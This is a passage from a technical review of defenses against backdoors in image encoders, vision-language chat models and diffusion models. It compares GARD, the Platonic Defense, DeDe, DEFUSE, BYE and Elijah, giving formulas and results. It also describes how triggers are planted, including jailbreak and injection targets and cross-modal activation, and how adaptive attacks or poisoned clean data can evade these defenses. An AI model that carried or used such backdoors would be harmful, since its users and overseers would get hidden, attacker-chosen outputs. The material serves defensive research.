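GARD also kept the ASR below 1% for the other two attacks and for all six on a ResNet-50. PAR did much better on the ResNet-50 than on the transformer, with an ASR of at most 2.5%, but it lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 10 points on five of the six attacks.

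When all the methods used the same 20,000 ImageNet images as GARD, the patch and BadCLIP attacks still succeeded at least 98% of the time after CleanCLIP and PAR. This may be partly due to less training rather than less data, because if CleanCLIP and PAR still ran for 10 epochs, they made only 1/25 as many updates as before.

GARD's clean accuracy on the transformer was between 57.6% and 61.7%, several points higher than CleanCLIP's in every case. This comparison favors GARD because it trained on labeled ImageNet images, with captions such as "a photo of a dog", and the accuracy test also used ImageNet. Wang, Cai and colleagues also ran GARD on 20,000 pairs from CC3M and tested how well the models matched images with ordinary captions. In that test, GARD's clean accuracy was lower than CleanCLIP's for all six attacks, by up to 6 points, while its ASR was still at most 2.6%.

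GARD's developers also tested it against two adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker repeatedly runs a short version of GARD while planting the backdoor and trains the backdoor to survive it. In the other, the attacker trains the model to be less sensitive to the alterations that GARD searches for. GARD reduced the ASR below 1% against both attacks, for both BadCLIP and BadVision. These tests are useful, but the developers designed them themselves, and no independent results are available yet.

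GARD's main weakness is that a few poisoned images in its clean data can defeat it. Adding one triggered image with the target label to the 20,000 clean ones raised BadCLIP's ASR after the defense from 0.8% to 19.0%. With two such images the ASR was 68.7%, and with 20 it was 98.8%. Clean accuracy stayed around 60%, so a defender could not have noticed the problem by checking it. A person could inspect 20,000 images more easily than 500,000, but would easily miss two bad ones, especially if the trigger is hard to see. Using fewer images makes inspection easier but weakens the defense. With 1,000 images, the ASR was 14.6% for BadCLIP and 87.6% for BadVision.

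## The Platonic Defense: checking an encoder's output against trusted models

Fine-tuning an encoder requires access to its weights, which some users don't have. For example, a company might rent an encoder through an online service that takes an image and returns an embedding. The company can't search the training data or retrain the model, but it can check each input as it arrives. This check only has to detect the backdoor when someone uses it, unlike a DECREE scan of the whole encoder.

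*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect encoder's embedding of an image with embeddings from encoders the defender trusts. The name refers to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models trained independently come to represent the world in similar ways. Chen, Dong and colleagues checked this on eight models by testing whether images close together in one model's embeddings are also close together in another's. They found substantial overlap between the trained models and almost none between untrained copies with the same architectures. If the trusted encoders place an image among dogs and the suspect encoder places it among bananas, the image may contain a trigger.

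### The energy score

Embeddings from different encoders can't be compared directly, because they have different lengths and their numbers mean different things. The defender therefore trains a network that converts them all to a common form. Let hₛ be the converted embedding from the suspect encoder and hₖ the one from the k-th of K trusted encoders. The network gives each image an energy E, defined by

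−E = α · (1/K) · Σₖ cos(hₛ, hₖ) + β,

where α and β are learned numbers. A low energy means that the embeddings fit together.

Training needs clean images but no labels and no examples of triggers. In a matched example, all the embeddings come from the same image. In a mismatched one, the suspect encoder's embedding, some of the trusted ones, or both come from other images. The network sees four mismatched examples for each matched one. It learns to minimize

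−log s(−E) for matched examples and −log(1 − s(−E)) for mismatched ones,

where s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. Suppose α is 5 and β is −1.4. An average similarity of 0.8 gives −E = 2.6 and a 93% probability of a match, while a similarity of 0.1 gives −E = −0.9 and a probability of 29%.

### Repairing an embedding

The defender can reject an image with a high energy or try to repair its embedding. For repair, Chen, Dong and colleagues train a second network, a denoiser D. They add random noise ε of strength σ to a clean embedding z, and train D to recover z from the noisy version and the trusted embeddings r. The loss is

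λ(σ) · ‖D(z + σε, r, σ) − z‖²,

where λ(σ) balances the different noise levels. If z̃ is a noisy embedding, then (D(z̃, r, σ) − z̃)/σ² estimates the direction in which it becomes more plausible given the trusted ones. Following this direction in 20 steps should produce the embedding that a clean version of the suspect encoder would have given. The result has the same format as before, so a downstream classifier can still use it.

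The main tests used two trusted encoders: DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and the image half of SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP. The table shows the average repair results on ImageNet.

| Suspect encoder | Attacks | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy on triggered images, before | Accuracy on triggered images, after | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only (DINO) | 7 | 99.2% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 66.5% | 77.5% |
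| CLIP | 2 | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 54.8% | 64.0% |

The defense was weakest against Noisy-Alignment, a data-poisoning attack on image-only encoders, which still had an ASR of about 18% after repair. Training one network for both detection and repair reduced this to 4.2%.

The main advantage of the Platonic Defense is repair, since its detection was good but not clearly better than that of earlier methods. Its average AUROC was 0.94 for image-only encoders and 0.95 for CLIP. Two older detectors, Decomp and Beatrix, seem to have done slightly better on image-only encoders, with 0.99 and 0.97. The local-density detector of Huang and colleagues apparently scored 1.00 on CLIP but only 0.31 on image-only encoders.

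Clean accuracy on the image-only encoders rose slightly after repair, so the trusted encoders were probably supplying much of the information. A defender with two good public encoders could often use one of those instead of repairing the suspect one. The defense makes more sense for someone who has already built a system on the suspect encoder's embeddings, or whose encoder does something the public ones can't.

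### What the guarantee covers

Chen, Dong and colleagues also prove that the ideal energy separates matched from mismatched embeddings. Let S be the suspect encoder's embedding and R the trusted ones. The average energy of mismatched examples exceeds that of matched ones by

I(S; R) + E_R[KL(P_S ‖ P_S|R)].

The first term is the mutual information, which measures how much R reveals about S. The second is an average distance between the distribution of S over all images and its distribution once R is known. This distance is never negative, so the gap is at least the mutual information, which is positive if the encoders represent images in related ways.

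A second result turns the gap into a minimum AUROC. If the trained network's gap is γ, and the energies vary around each average no more widely than a bell curve with standard deviation κ, then

AUROC ≥ 1 − 2·exp(−γ²/8κ²).

This guarantees 0.98 when γ is 6κ and 0.73 when it is 4κ. When γ is 2κ, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Chen, Dong and colleagues note that the condition always holds if the energy stays within a fixed range, with κ equal to half the width of that range. But γ can't exceed the full width, 2κ, so in that case the formula guarantees nothing, and a sharper version in their appendix guarantees at most 0.63. A useful guarantee requires energies that stay close to their averages.

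A bigger limitation is that the proof takes "mismatched" to mean that the suspect embedding is unrelated to the image, as if it came from another picture chosen at random. An attacker, however, chooses the target deliberately. A backdoor that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs produces an embedding of a traffic sign, which probably fits the trusted embeddings much better than a random one would. An attacker could also train the encoder to move a triggered image's embedding only far enough to change the classifier's answer. The theorem gives no lower bound on the energy in these cases. The experiments show that the defense works against several existing attacks, but Chen, Dong and colleagues do not report testing it against an attack trained to keep the energy low.

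The informed attacker in their test instead corrupts the trusted encoders. With four clean references, accuracy on triggered images was 62.5% and the attack success rate (ASR) was 0%. Corrupting SigLIP2 alone raised the ASR to 25.7%, while corrupting any one of the other three made little difference. With both SigLIP2 and DINOv2 corrupted, the ASR was 70.3%, and with all four it was 100%. The default version uses only SigLIP2 and DINOv2 as references, so it has less protection than this test might suggest.

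A trusted encoder could realistically be corrupted even if no attacker targets it specifically. Public encoders are often trained on overlapping collections of web images, so the same poisoned images could end up in the training data of both the suspect encoder and a trusted one.

### DeDe

Another way to check an embedding is to rebuild the image from it. If an image of a cat has the embedding of an airplane, the rebuilt image should not match the original. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) trains a decoder for this purpose on unlabeled images.

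An embedding leaves out most of an image's colors, textures and background, so even a clean picture is hard to rebuild from it alone. DeDe therefore also gives the decoder a few visible patches of the original. During training it hides about 90% of the image, and during testing about 99%, so that the decoder has to rely mostly on the embedding. The suspicion score is

‖x − h(f(x), b)‖²,

where f(x) is the embedding, b encodes the visible patches and h is the decoder. DeDe flags an image if this error is more than 1.5 times the average error in training. A small trigger is unlikely to be fully visible in the remaining patches, so the decoder can't simply copy it.

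Hou and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.98 for BadEncoder and 0.997 for DRUPE, an extension of BadEncoder that makes triggered embeddings blend in with ordinary ones. For CLIP, the AUROC was 1.0 for a patch attack and 0.925 for BadCLIP. The decoder's training images don't have to resemble the encoder's own data, but the choice can affect detection. Training the decoder on STL-10 instead of ImageNet lowered the AUROC for BadCLIP to 0.80.

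DeDe's AUROC against the spectral attack of Li and colleagues was 0.91, but Hou and colleagues had adjusted DeDe for that attack. They left more of each image visible during training and added embeddings of random noise, because the attack puts triggered images far from normal ones. A real defender wouldn't know to do this. Hou and colleagues don't report any attack designed to evade DeDe.

Others have had less success with DeDe, including Jin and colleagues in the test described earlier. The paper on DEFUSE, a competing method, reports that DeDe's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) ranged from 0.46 to 0.73 across seven attacks. AUPRC summarizes what share of the flagged images really contain a trigger as the cut-off for flagging changes. Guessing would score about 0.5 if half the test images contained triggers, as seems to have been the case.

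Chen, Gui and colleagues, who developed DEFUSE, blame image size. They used 224-by-224-pixel images and say that the original tests used 64-by-64 ones. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Hou and colleagues also used 224-by-224 images for CLIP and reported perfect detection of the patch attack, for which DeDe's AUPRC was only 0.59 in the DEFUSE paper.

The visible patches may be a better explanation. If they reveal enough of the picture, the decoder can rebuild it without using the embedding. Chen, Gui and colleagues tested this on small pictures of traffic signs. As they shrank the trigger, the rebuilt pictures improved and the AUROC fell. With a trigger of size 4, the AUROC was 0.82, but the attack still succeeded 96% of the time.

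### DEFUSE

DEFUSE replaces DeDe's decoder with SDXL, a public text-to-image model. The defender fine-tunes SDXL to accept an embedding from the suspect encoder in place of a written prompt. SDXL can already generate natural images, so it can fill in details that the embedding lacks without being given any part of the original image.

The rebuilt picture won't match the original pixel by pixel. A dog may face the other way, for example. DEFUSE therefore compares the two pictures with a trusted encoder φ, usually DINOv2. The score is

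cos(φ(x), φ(G(f(x)))),

where G is the fine-tuned generator, and a low score is suspicious. This comparison worked much better than measuring pixel differences. For a patch attack on CLIP, the AUROC was 0.997 with DINOv2 and 0.735 with squared pixel distance. It also means that DEFUSE, like the Platonic Defense, depends on a trusted encoder.

The AUPRC was between 0.81 and 0.96 on the seven attacks, and lowest for DRUPE and SSL-Backdoor. SDXL had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, but DEFUSE also worked on other kinds of images, with an AUROC of 0.90 on chest X-rays and 0.98 on skin lesions.

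Chen, Gui and colleagues tested the defense against an attacker who knows the whole system and adds faint noise to a triggered image so that the rebuilt picture matches it more closely. This reduced the AUROC to 0.78. When they added random noise before the check, it rose back to 0.90. The test used only 50 images, and they don't report how many still activated the backdoor after the attacker's changes. Poisoning the data used to fine-tune SDXL had little effect, even with 30,000 triggered images, about 3% of the total.

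### Why rebuilding is a poor way to repair

A defender could also try to repair a suspicious image. DEFUSE partly regenerates the image and gives the result to the encoder. On two attacks against CLIP, this reduced the ASR from 95.2% to 8.0% and from 88.9% to 0%. However, accuracy on the triggered images rose only to 22.0% and 28.4%, compared with about 60% on clean images.

Chen, Dong and colleagues tried something similar with DeDe's decoder. They kept the encoder and decoder fixed and adjusted the suspicious embedding step by step to reduce the rebuilding error. The table shows three of their settings for an image-only encoder attacked with BadEncoder.

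| Setting | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 88.4% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 50 steps, moderate step size | 55.2% | 0.0% | 37.7% |
| 100 steps, moderate step size | 47.4% | 0.1% | 22.5% |
| 50 steps, large step size | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy on triggered images never exceeded 0.2%. The adjustment moved the embedding away from the attacker's target but not toward the right class, and it also damaged clean embeddings. On CLIP, accuracy on triggered images never exceeded 1.7%. A low ASR can therefore mean that the model now gives a different wrong answer. The trusted encoders in the Platonic Defense help because they contain information about what the image shows.

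### BackdoorIDS

*BackdoorIDS* needs no trusted model and no other images. It covers more and more of the input and tracks how the suspect encoder's embedding changes.

When an image contains a trigger, a backdoored encoder responds almost entirely to that trigger. As more of the image is hidden, the embedding stays nearly the same until enough of the trigger is covered that it stops working. The embedding then jumps to one that reflects the rest of the image. The embedding of a clean image should change more gradually.

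The method divides an image into 256 patches and covers them one by one in random order. It uses only the first three-quarters of the resulting embeddings, because even clean embeddings change abruptly when the image is almost fully covered. It then groups them with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that joins points within a chosen radius of each other. The radius is the average distance among the first five embeddings, multiplied by a factor s. The method flags the image if the embeddings form more than one cluster.

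Suppose s is 10. If the first five embeddings of a triggered image are on average 0.002 apart, the radius is 0.02, and a later jump of 0.3 splits the sequence into two clusters. For a clean image, the first five might be on average 0.02 apart, which gives a radius of 0.2, so changes of 0.05 from one embedding to the next would leave a single cluster.

This method doesn't assume the trigger is a patch, since a blended trigger also stops working when enough of it is hidden. But the defender has to choose s, and a low value catches more triggers but raises more false alarms. The best value also differs between small encoders and large ones such as CLIP, whose clean embeddings start out closer together. An attacker might be able to avoid the sudden jump by training the encoder to respond in proportion to how much of the trigger is visible, although a partly hidden trigger would then be less effective.

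### BDetCLIP

*BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP's text encoder instead. A clean picture of a goldfish should match a description of a goldfish's shape and color better than a caption that names a goldfish and then describes a city street. A triggered image's embedding depends mainly on a meaningless pattern, so changing the text this way should affect how well the image matches it less.

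For each class j, GPT-4 writes several accurate descriptions and one unrelated sentence, which the defender attaches to a basic caption for that class. Let v be the image's embedding, aⱼ the average embedding of the accurate descriptions and bⱼ the embedding of the caption with the unrelated sentence. The score is

Ω = Σⱼ [cos(v, aⱼ) − cos(v, bⱼ)],

and BDetCLIP flags images whose score is below a threshold. The sum covers every class because the defender doesn't know what the image shows. With 1,000 classes, an average difference of 0.05 gives a score of 50, and one of 0.01 gives a score of 10.

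Niu and colleagues also found that open models such as LLaMA3-8B can write the texts. The method can't be used on an image-only encoder, and it requires a list of classes. It uses the list mainly to provide many comparisons and, unlike Neural Cleanse, doesn't search for a trigger for each class.

### Access and cost

All five methods can work with only embeddings from the suspect model, but they differ in what other resources they need and how much computation they use per image.

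| Method | Other requirements | Work for each image, besides the usual embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Platonic Defense | Trusted encoders, clean unlabeled images | One pass through each trusted encoder and the scoring network, plus 20 steps for repair |
| DeDe | Unlabeled images | One pass through a small decoder and its patch encoder |
| DEFUSE | Public image generator, trusted encoder, unlabeled images | 20 to 30 steps of image generation, then two passes through the trusted encoder |
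| BackdoorIDS | None | About 190 more passes through the suspect encoder |
| BDetCLIP | CLIP's text encoder, class names, a language model | Comparisons with stored text embeddings |

The first three also need training for each suspect encoder. DeDe's training took 71 minutes with 50,000 small images on one consumer graphics card. BackdoorIDS avoids this training, but its extra passes could be expensive for someone who pays for each embedding.

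False alarms may be a bigger problem than computing time, because triggered images are usually rare. DEFUSE caught 93.4% of BadEncoder's triggered images, and 84.3% of the images it flagged were triggered. If half the test images contained a trigger, DEFUSE must also have flagged about 17% of the clean ones. At those rates, about 95% of alarms would be false if only 1 in 100 images had a trigger. A user could set a stricter threshold, which would miss more triggers, or send flagged images to a second check instead of rejecting them.

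## Vision-language chat models: filtering and regularizing their fine-tuning

A vision-language chat model such as LLaVA-1.5 has three parts. An image encoder, often CLIP's, produces an embedding for each small square of the picture. A connecting layer, the projector, converts these embeddings into the kind that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted image and the user's question as a single sequence and writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

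People often adapt a vision-language chat model by fine-tuning the language model and the projector while leaving the encoder unchanged. They may not control the training data. For example, a company that sells fine-tuning as a service trains on whatever examples its customers upload.

### Attack targets in open-ended text

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on these models, covers five attack targets:

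- Targeted refusal: the model declines the request with a fixed sentence.
- Malicious injection: the model answers normally and then adds the attacker's sentence.
- Jailbreak: the model complies with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse.
- Concept substitution: the model replaces one thing with another in a fluent answer, such as a car with a banana.
- Perceptual hijack: the model answers as if it had seen a picture of the attacker's choice, which was the Mona Lisa in the tests.

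Targeted refusal is the only attack that always produces the same text, and even then a defender wouldn't know which sentence to search for. With concept substitution, two triggered answers may share only the word "banana". Defenses for chat models therefore examine how the model processes the image, or how its answer changes when the image changes.

### Where the backdoor can sit

The benchmark also compares backdoors planted in different parts of the model. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) when the trigger is a small patch of random noise and the poisoning rate is 5%.

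| Part trained on poisoned data | Refusal | Injection | Jailbreak | Substitution | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 99.8% | 86.8% | 97.1% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model | 99.6% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and projector | 99.3% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| All three | 99.9% | 100% | 99.7% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

Either the encoder or the language model can hold a working backdoor, so checking only one of them can't rule out a backdoor in the whole model. Backdoors in the encoder worked better for perceptual hijack, which makes the model respond as if it saw a different picture, while backdoors in the language model worked better for swapping one word for another. The projector wasn't tested alone. Backdooring it together with the language model made a large difference only for perceptual hijack.

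An attacker can also activate a backdoor through a different kind of input from the one used to plant it. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) start with a model that responds to a trigger word in the question. They then alter an image until part of its converted embedding resembles the embedding of that word. This image activates the backdoor even though the question contains no trigger and the image encoder is unchanged. The attacker needs the model's weights and must know the original trigger. A defender who searched only the training images for triggers would find none.

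### Text triggers and image triggers

Text triggers are the most reliable. *BackdoorVLM* tests twelve attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, mostly by adding about 200 poisoned examples to 20,000 clean ones (roughly 1%). The table shows the ASR of four triggers for two of the targets.

| Trigger | LLaVA, refusal | LLaVA, substitution | Qwen, refusal | Qwen, substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up word in the question | 100% | 73.0% | 99.9% | 77.5% |
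| Patch | 0% | 17.1% | 5.2% | 19.9% |
| Blended picture | 97.3% | 70.2% | 64.3% | 36.3% |
| Patch and word together | 100% | 77.5% | 100% | 38.8% |

The patch trigger was nearly useless at this poisoning rate. Even for substitution on LLaVA, its attack success rate (ASR) was only 17.1%, and the model made the same substitution 11.2% of the time without the trigger. With 5% of the data poisoned, however, the patch's ASR for refusal on LLaVA was 99.0%.

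When the attacker combined a patch with a word, the models mostly learned to respond to the word. On LLaVA, the word alone produced the refusal every time and the patch alone never did. An attacker can make the backdoor require both by adding training examples that pair only one of them with a normal answer. For the VL-Trojan attack, this reduced the ASR of the text trigger alone from 100% to 9.3%, while the two triggers together still worked 98.8% of the time.

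*BackdoorVLM* tests no defenses, and lists this as a limitation.

### BYE

*Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes BYE ("Believe Your Eyes"), a filter for the fine-tuning data that needs no clean examples or second model. It relies on attention, the weights that determine how much each token contributes to the next step of the computation. When LLaVA answers a question about a clean image, its attention is spread over the relevant parts of the picture. When the image contains a patch trigger, attention in some layers concentrates on the patch.

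The defender first fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor, and then runs every training example through it. For each layer, the defender records how much attention the model pays to each image token as it begins its answer. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens. If aₜ is the share of attention on token t, averaged over the layer's parallel attention units, the entropy is

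H = −Σₜ aₜ · log aₜ.

Attention spread evenly over all 576 tokens has an entropy of about 6.4, compared with about 1.4 when it is spread evenly over only four. Poisoned examples should therefore have low entropy.

Many layers show no such difference, so BYE selects the ones that do. For each layer, it fits two bell curves to the entropies of all the training examples and calculates

|μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²),

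where μ₁ and μ₂ are the centers of the curves and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. BYE keeps a layer if the result is at least 2. Curves centered at 5.2 and 4.0, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.3, give 2.4, so BYE would keep that layer. If the centers were only 0.5 apart, the result would be 1 and BYE would ignore the layer.

The defender then averages each example's entropy over the selected layers, fits two bell curves to these averages, and deletes the examples in the lower group. Finally, the defender repeats the fine-tuning on the remaining data.

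Selecting layers makes a large difference. On ScienceQA, a set of illustrated science questions, only 48.1% of the examples BYE deleted were poisoned when it used every layer, compared with 98.8% when it used only the layers that met the threshold of 2. At a threshold of 3, no layer qualified and the method could not run.

### What BYE removed

Rong and colleagues tested BYE on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They poisoned 10% of the training data by putting a small black square in the middle of the image and using "Backdoor Attack!" as the answer. The task score in the table is accuracy, except on Flickr30k, where it is CIDEr, a measure of how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

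| Model and dataset | Task score before | Task score after | ASR before | ASR after | Poisoned examples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 91.7 | 89.6 | 97.3% | 0.1% | 94.7% |
| LLaVA, IconQA (diagrams) | 80.5 | 83.4 | 87.9% | 0.0% | 86.4% |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k (captions) | 71.0 | 70.6 | 82.8% | 1.4% | 80.3% |
| LLaVA, RSVQA (satellite images) | 72.0 | 72.8 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 99.4% |
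| InternVL, ScienceQA | 91.5 | 92.1 | 97.1% | 9.0% | 97.9% |
| InternVL, IconQA | 90.0 | 90.0 | 92.1% | 6.9% | 91.0% |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 48.6 | 47.2 | 76.6% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| InternVL, RSVQA | 65.2 | 66.1 | 99.8% | 7.2% | 99.8% |

The task scores hardly changed, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply in every case. ZIP, which tries to clean each test image with a diffusion model, did worse on both measures. On Flickr30k with LLaVA, it lowered the task score from 71.0 to 36.9 and left an ASR of 6.6%.

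BYE can succeed without finding all the poison. On IconQA with LLaVA, it missed about 136 of 1,000 poisoned examples, which then made up 1.5% of the filtered data, and the ASR was still zero. This fits the benchmark's finding that a patch trigger rarely works at a poisoning rate of 1%. A trigger word or a blended picture can work at that rate, so missing as many examples with those triggers might leave a working backdoor. But the amount of poison left doesn't fully explain the ASR. On RSVQA with InternVL, BYE missed only about 2 of 1,000 poisoned examples, and the ASR was 7.2%.

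To make the attack harder to detect, Rong and colleagues also put several patches in each image, which should divide the model's attention. BYE found 88.6% of these poisoned examples, and the ASR after retraining was 1.2%, but about a fifth of the examples it deleted were clean. That share was similar with a checkerboard patch.

All of these triggers are patches. *BackdoorIDS* points out that methods based on concentrated attention struggle with blended triggers, which cover the whole image. Heatmaps in *BackdoorVLM* support this, although they show only two example pictures. The encoder's attention was sharply focused on a patch trigger but more spread out for a blended one. The blended trigger was also more effective than the patch at a low poisoning rate, so the lack of tests on blended triggers is a serious gap.

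The 10% poisoning rate is also high. Two bell curves fit well when a tenth of the examples form their own group, but with only a few dozen poisoned examples, the lower curve might describe unusual clean images instead. Rong and colleagues don't test lower rates or unpoisoned data. On clean data, the threshold for selecting layers might prevent BYE from deleting anything, but only if no layer divides ordinary images into two groups.

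### Cross-view regularization

A defender could also keep all the data and change the training so that the model doesn't learn the backdoor. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, do this by showing the model two versions of every training image with the same question. One version is the original, and the other has a random region covering 1% to 5% of the picture hidden, replaced with noise or scrambled.

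They argue that a normal answer will vary a little between the two versions, while a backdoored model will give the attacker's answer both times. The training loss therefore penalizes answers that don't change:

L = L_task + λ₁·L_patch + λ₂·L_view + λ₃·L_ent.

L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and the λs are weights. The other terms are averages of the following quantities:

- L_patch: ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖², the squared distance between the model's internal features for the original x and the altered version x̃.
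- L_view: cos(p, p̃), the similarity between the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token in the two versions.
- L_ent: max(0, H₀ − H(p)), which is positive when the entropy H of those probabilities falls below a chosen minimum H₀.

L_patch keeps the model's internal representation of the image stable, so that no small region matters too much. L_view pushes apart the token probabilities for the two versions. L_ent discourages the model from satisfying L_view by becoming extremely confident in different tokens for each version.

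The argument for L_view is questionable. Hiding a small part of the background shouldn't change the correct answer to "What color is the car?" During fine-tuning, the model also predicts each token of a fixed reference answer, so a well-trained model should give similar probabilities for both versions of a clean image. L_view would then penalize correct behavior too, which may explain part of the loss in caption quality.

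Fang and colleagues tested the method on three models, OpenFlamingo, Otter and BLIP-2, and counted an attack as successful if the output contained the word "banana". On OpenFlamingo with COCO, a standard captioning dataset, six attacks had ASRs between 96.7% and 98.9% without the defense. With it, the ASR was 48.7% for a patch, 58.6% for a blended trigger, 45.8% for warping, 38.7% for a low-frequency pattern and 27.1%, the lowest, for a trigger that changes with each image. Results were slightly worse on the other two models. For a model trained on clean data, adding the defense lowered the CIDEr score from 98.9 to 89.4.

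Cross-view regularization weakens these backdoors but leaves them usable, since an attacker can often try more than once. The older methods in the comparison did worse. Against the patch on Flickr30k, the ASR was 53.0% with cross-view regularization, 71.3% after fine-pruning and 88.5% with STRIP. The paper does not compare cross-view regularization with BYE.

L_patch may account for most of the improvement, although Fang and colleagues call L_view the core of the method. When they added the terms one at a time against the patch attack, L_patch reduced the ASR from 98.1% to 65.6%, adding L_view reduced it to 53.7%, and adding L_ent reduced it to 48.7%. The order could affect these figures, because the first term added has the most room to lower the ASR.

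They describe the method as suited to "low-to-moderate" poisoning rates, with at most one poisoned example in each training batch. They also claim that it works with a single poisoned sample, but all the reported attacks used a rate of 5%. The defense roughly doubles the computation for training and adds none when the model is in use.

### Text triggers and tampered encoders

Neither defense has been tested on a trigger that appears only in the text, the kind that worked best in *BackdoorVLM*. The closest test is Fang and colleagues' Dual-Key attack, which needs one trigger in the image and another in the question. Its ASR fell from 98.9% to 30.7%, but this doesn't show what would happen if the trigger in the question were enough on its own.

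BYE would probably have trouble detecting a text trigger, because it measures only how attention is distributed within the image, and a trigger word need not concentrate attention on one small part of the picture. Cross-view regularization might do better, since the attacker's answer would be the same for both versions of the image.

Both methods also assume that the poison is in the fine-tuning data. If an attacker tampers with the image encoder instead, the training images may contain no trigger, and BYE would have nothing to remove. A defender could scan the encoder with DECREE before using it, or check each image when a user submits it. *BackdoorIDS* tests the second option on LLaVA-1.5 with BadVision, an attack that tampers only with the encoder. The detector found 97% of triggered images, compared with 7% for DeDe, and reduced the ASR from 99% to 3%. It also flagged 23.8% of clean images,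 and counting those as failures lowered the CIDEr score from 85.3 to 68.7.

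## Elijah: recovering the trigger of a backdoored diffusion model

Many attacks on image generators make the model produce one fixed picture, even though its normal output is as open-ended as a chat model's. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for diffusion models, distinguishes five attack targets: a fixed image, an added patch, an added object, a replaced object and a changed style. Attacks that put the trigger in the starting noise usually target a fixed image, while most of the others put it in the written prompt.

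A defender can't try every possible target picture, but *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) showed how to search for the trigger without knowing the target.

### From shifted noise to a chosen picture

A diffusion model learns from images to which its developer has added random noise. After t of T steps (often 1,000), the noisy image is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε,

where x₀ is the original image and ε is noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every pixel. The number aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the last image, x_T, is practically pure noise. A network M sees xₜ and t and learns to predict ε by minimizing ‖ε − M(xₜ, t)‖².

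To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each step:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√bₜ) · [xₜ − (1 − bₜ)/√(1 − aₜ) · M(xₜ, t)] + σₜ·z.

Here bₜ is aₜ/aₜ₋₁, and σₜ·z is a small amount of fresh noise.

In an attack called BadDiffusion, the attacker also trains the model on a target picture x* that gradually turns into a trigger r:

xₜ = √aₜ · x* + (1 − √aₜ) · r + √(1 − aₜ) · ε.

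When aₜ is 0.25, this is half the target plus half the trigger, with noise of strength 0.87. When aₜ reaches 0, only r + ε is left, which is noise with mean r instead of 0. The model learns to reverse both processes, so it still generates ordinary images from ordinary noise but produces the attacker's picture when a faint gray box or stop sign is added to the noise.

TrojDiff also weakens the noise, so generation starts from (1 − γ)·r + γ·ε, where γ is between 0 and 1. The attacker has to switch to a different denoising formula to activate this backdoor. VillanDiffusion extends BadDiffusion to other kinds of diffusion model and to faster samplers, which denoise in fewer steps.

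All three attacks require control over the starting noise. If a service draws its own noise, an outsider has no obvious way to add the trigger. However, BadDiffusion also works on inpainting, where the user supplies an image and the model fills in a missing part, and that image can contain the trigger.

### Searching for the shift

Triggered noise starts with a mean of r, and this shift must be gone when the picture is finished. In BadDiffusion, the trigger's contribution to xₜ is (1 − √aₜ)·r, so the model must remove a little of the trigger at every step, which requires its noise predictions to contain some multiple of the trigger. An and colleagues realized that this component of the predictions doesn't depend on the target picture.

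They look for it only at step T, where the defender can produce inputs by drawing random noise. For a candidate trigger τ, the search minimizes

‖average of M(ε + τ, T) over many ε − λ·τ‖,

where λ is the fraction of the trigger that should appear in the prediction. An and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 on some of their models and chose 0.5. The search needs the model's weights but no images.

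Suppose an image has one pixel and the trigger's value is 1. If the random noise is −0.3, the triggered input is 0.7. A model with the BadDiffusion backdoor predicts the noise plus about half the trigger, which is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2. The noise averages to zero over many draws, so the average prediction is 0.5. When τ equals the trigger's value of 1, the objective is |0.5 − 0.5 × 1| = 0.

A clean model is trained to treat its whole input at step T as noise, so it would predict 0.7. Its average prediction is 1, so the objective is |1 − 0.5| = 0.5. For any other candidate τ, the objective is also half of τ's size, so the search would shrink τ toward 0.

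A τ of 0 also gives a perfect score on the backdoored model, and Elijah's objective doesn't exclude it. The search starts from random values between 0 and 1 and stops after a fixed number of rounds. Real networks respond less predictably to unfamiliar inputs than this one-pixel model, so the search can return a pattern for a clean model too. The defender therefore needs a separate test to decide whether the pattern activates a backdoor.

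### Detection and removal

The defender adds the recovered trigger to 16 samples of noise and generates an image from each. The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of these images,

S = average of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ over all pairs i ≠ j.

A low S suggests a backdoor, because a working trigger produces the same picture every time. Elijah also measures how noisy the images are, because the attacker's target is normally a proper picture, while a clean model tends to produce poor images from shifted noise.

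An and colleagues train a random forest, a standard classifier, to decide from the two measurements whether a model is backdoored. Its training data come from clean models and models backdoored with a different attack. A defender who has only clean models can instead set a threshold on either measurement that flags 5% of those models.

To remove the backdoor, the defender keeps a frozen copy M₀ of the model and trains the original to minimize

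‖M(ε + τ, T) − M₀(ε, T)‖ + ‖M(ε, T) − M₀(ε, T)‖ + L_train.

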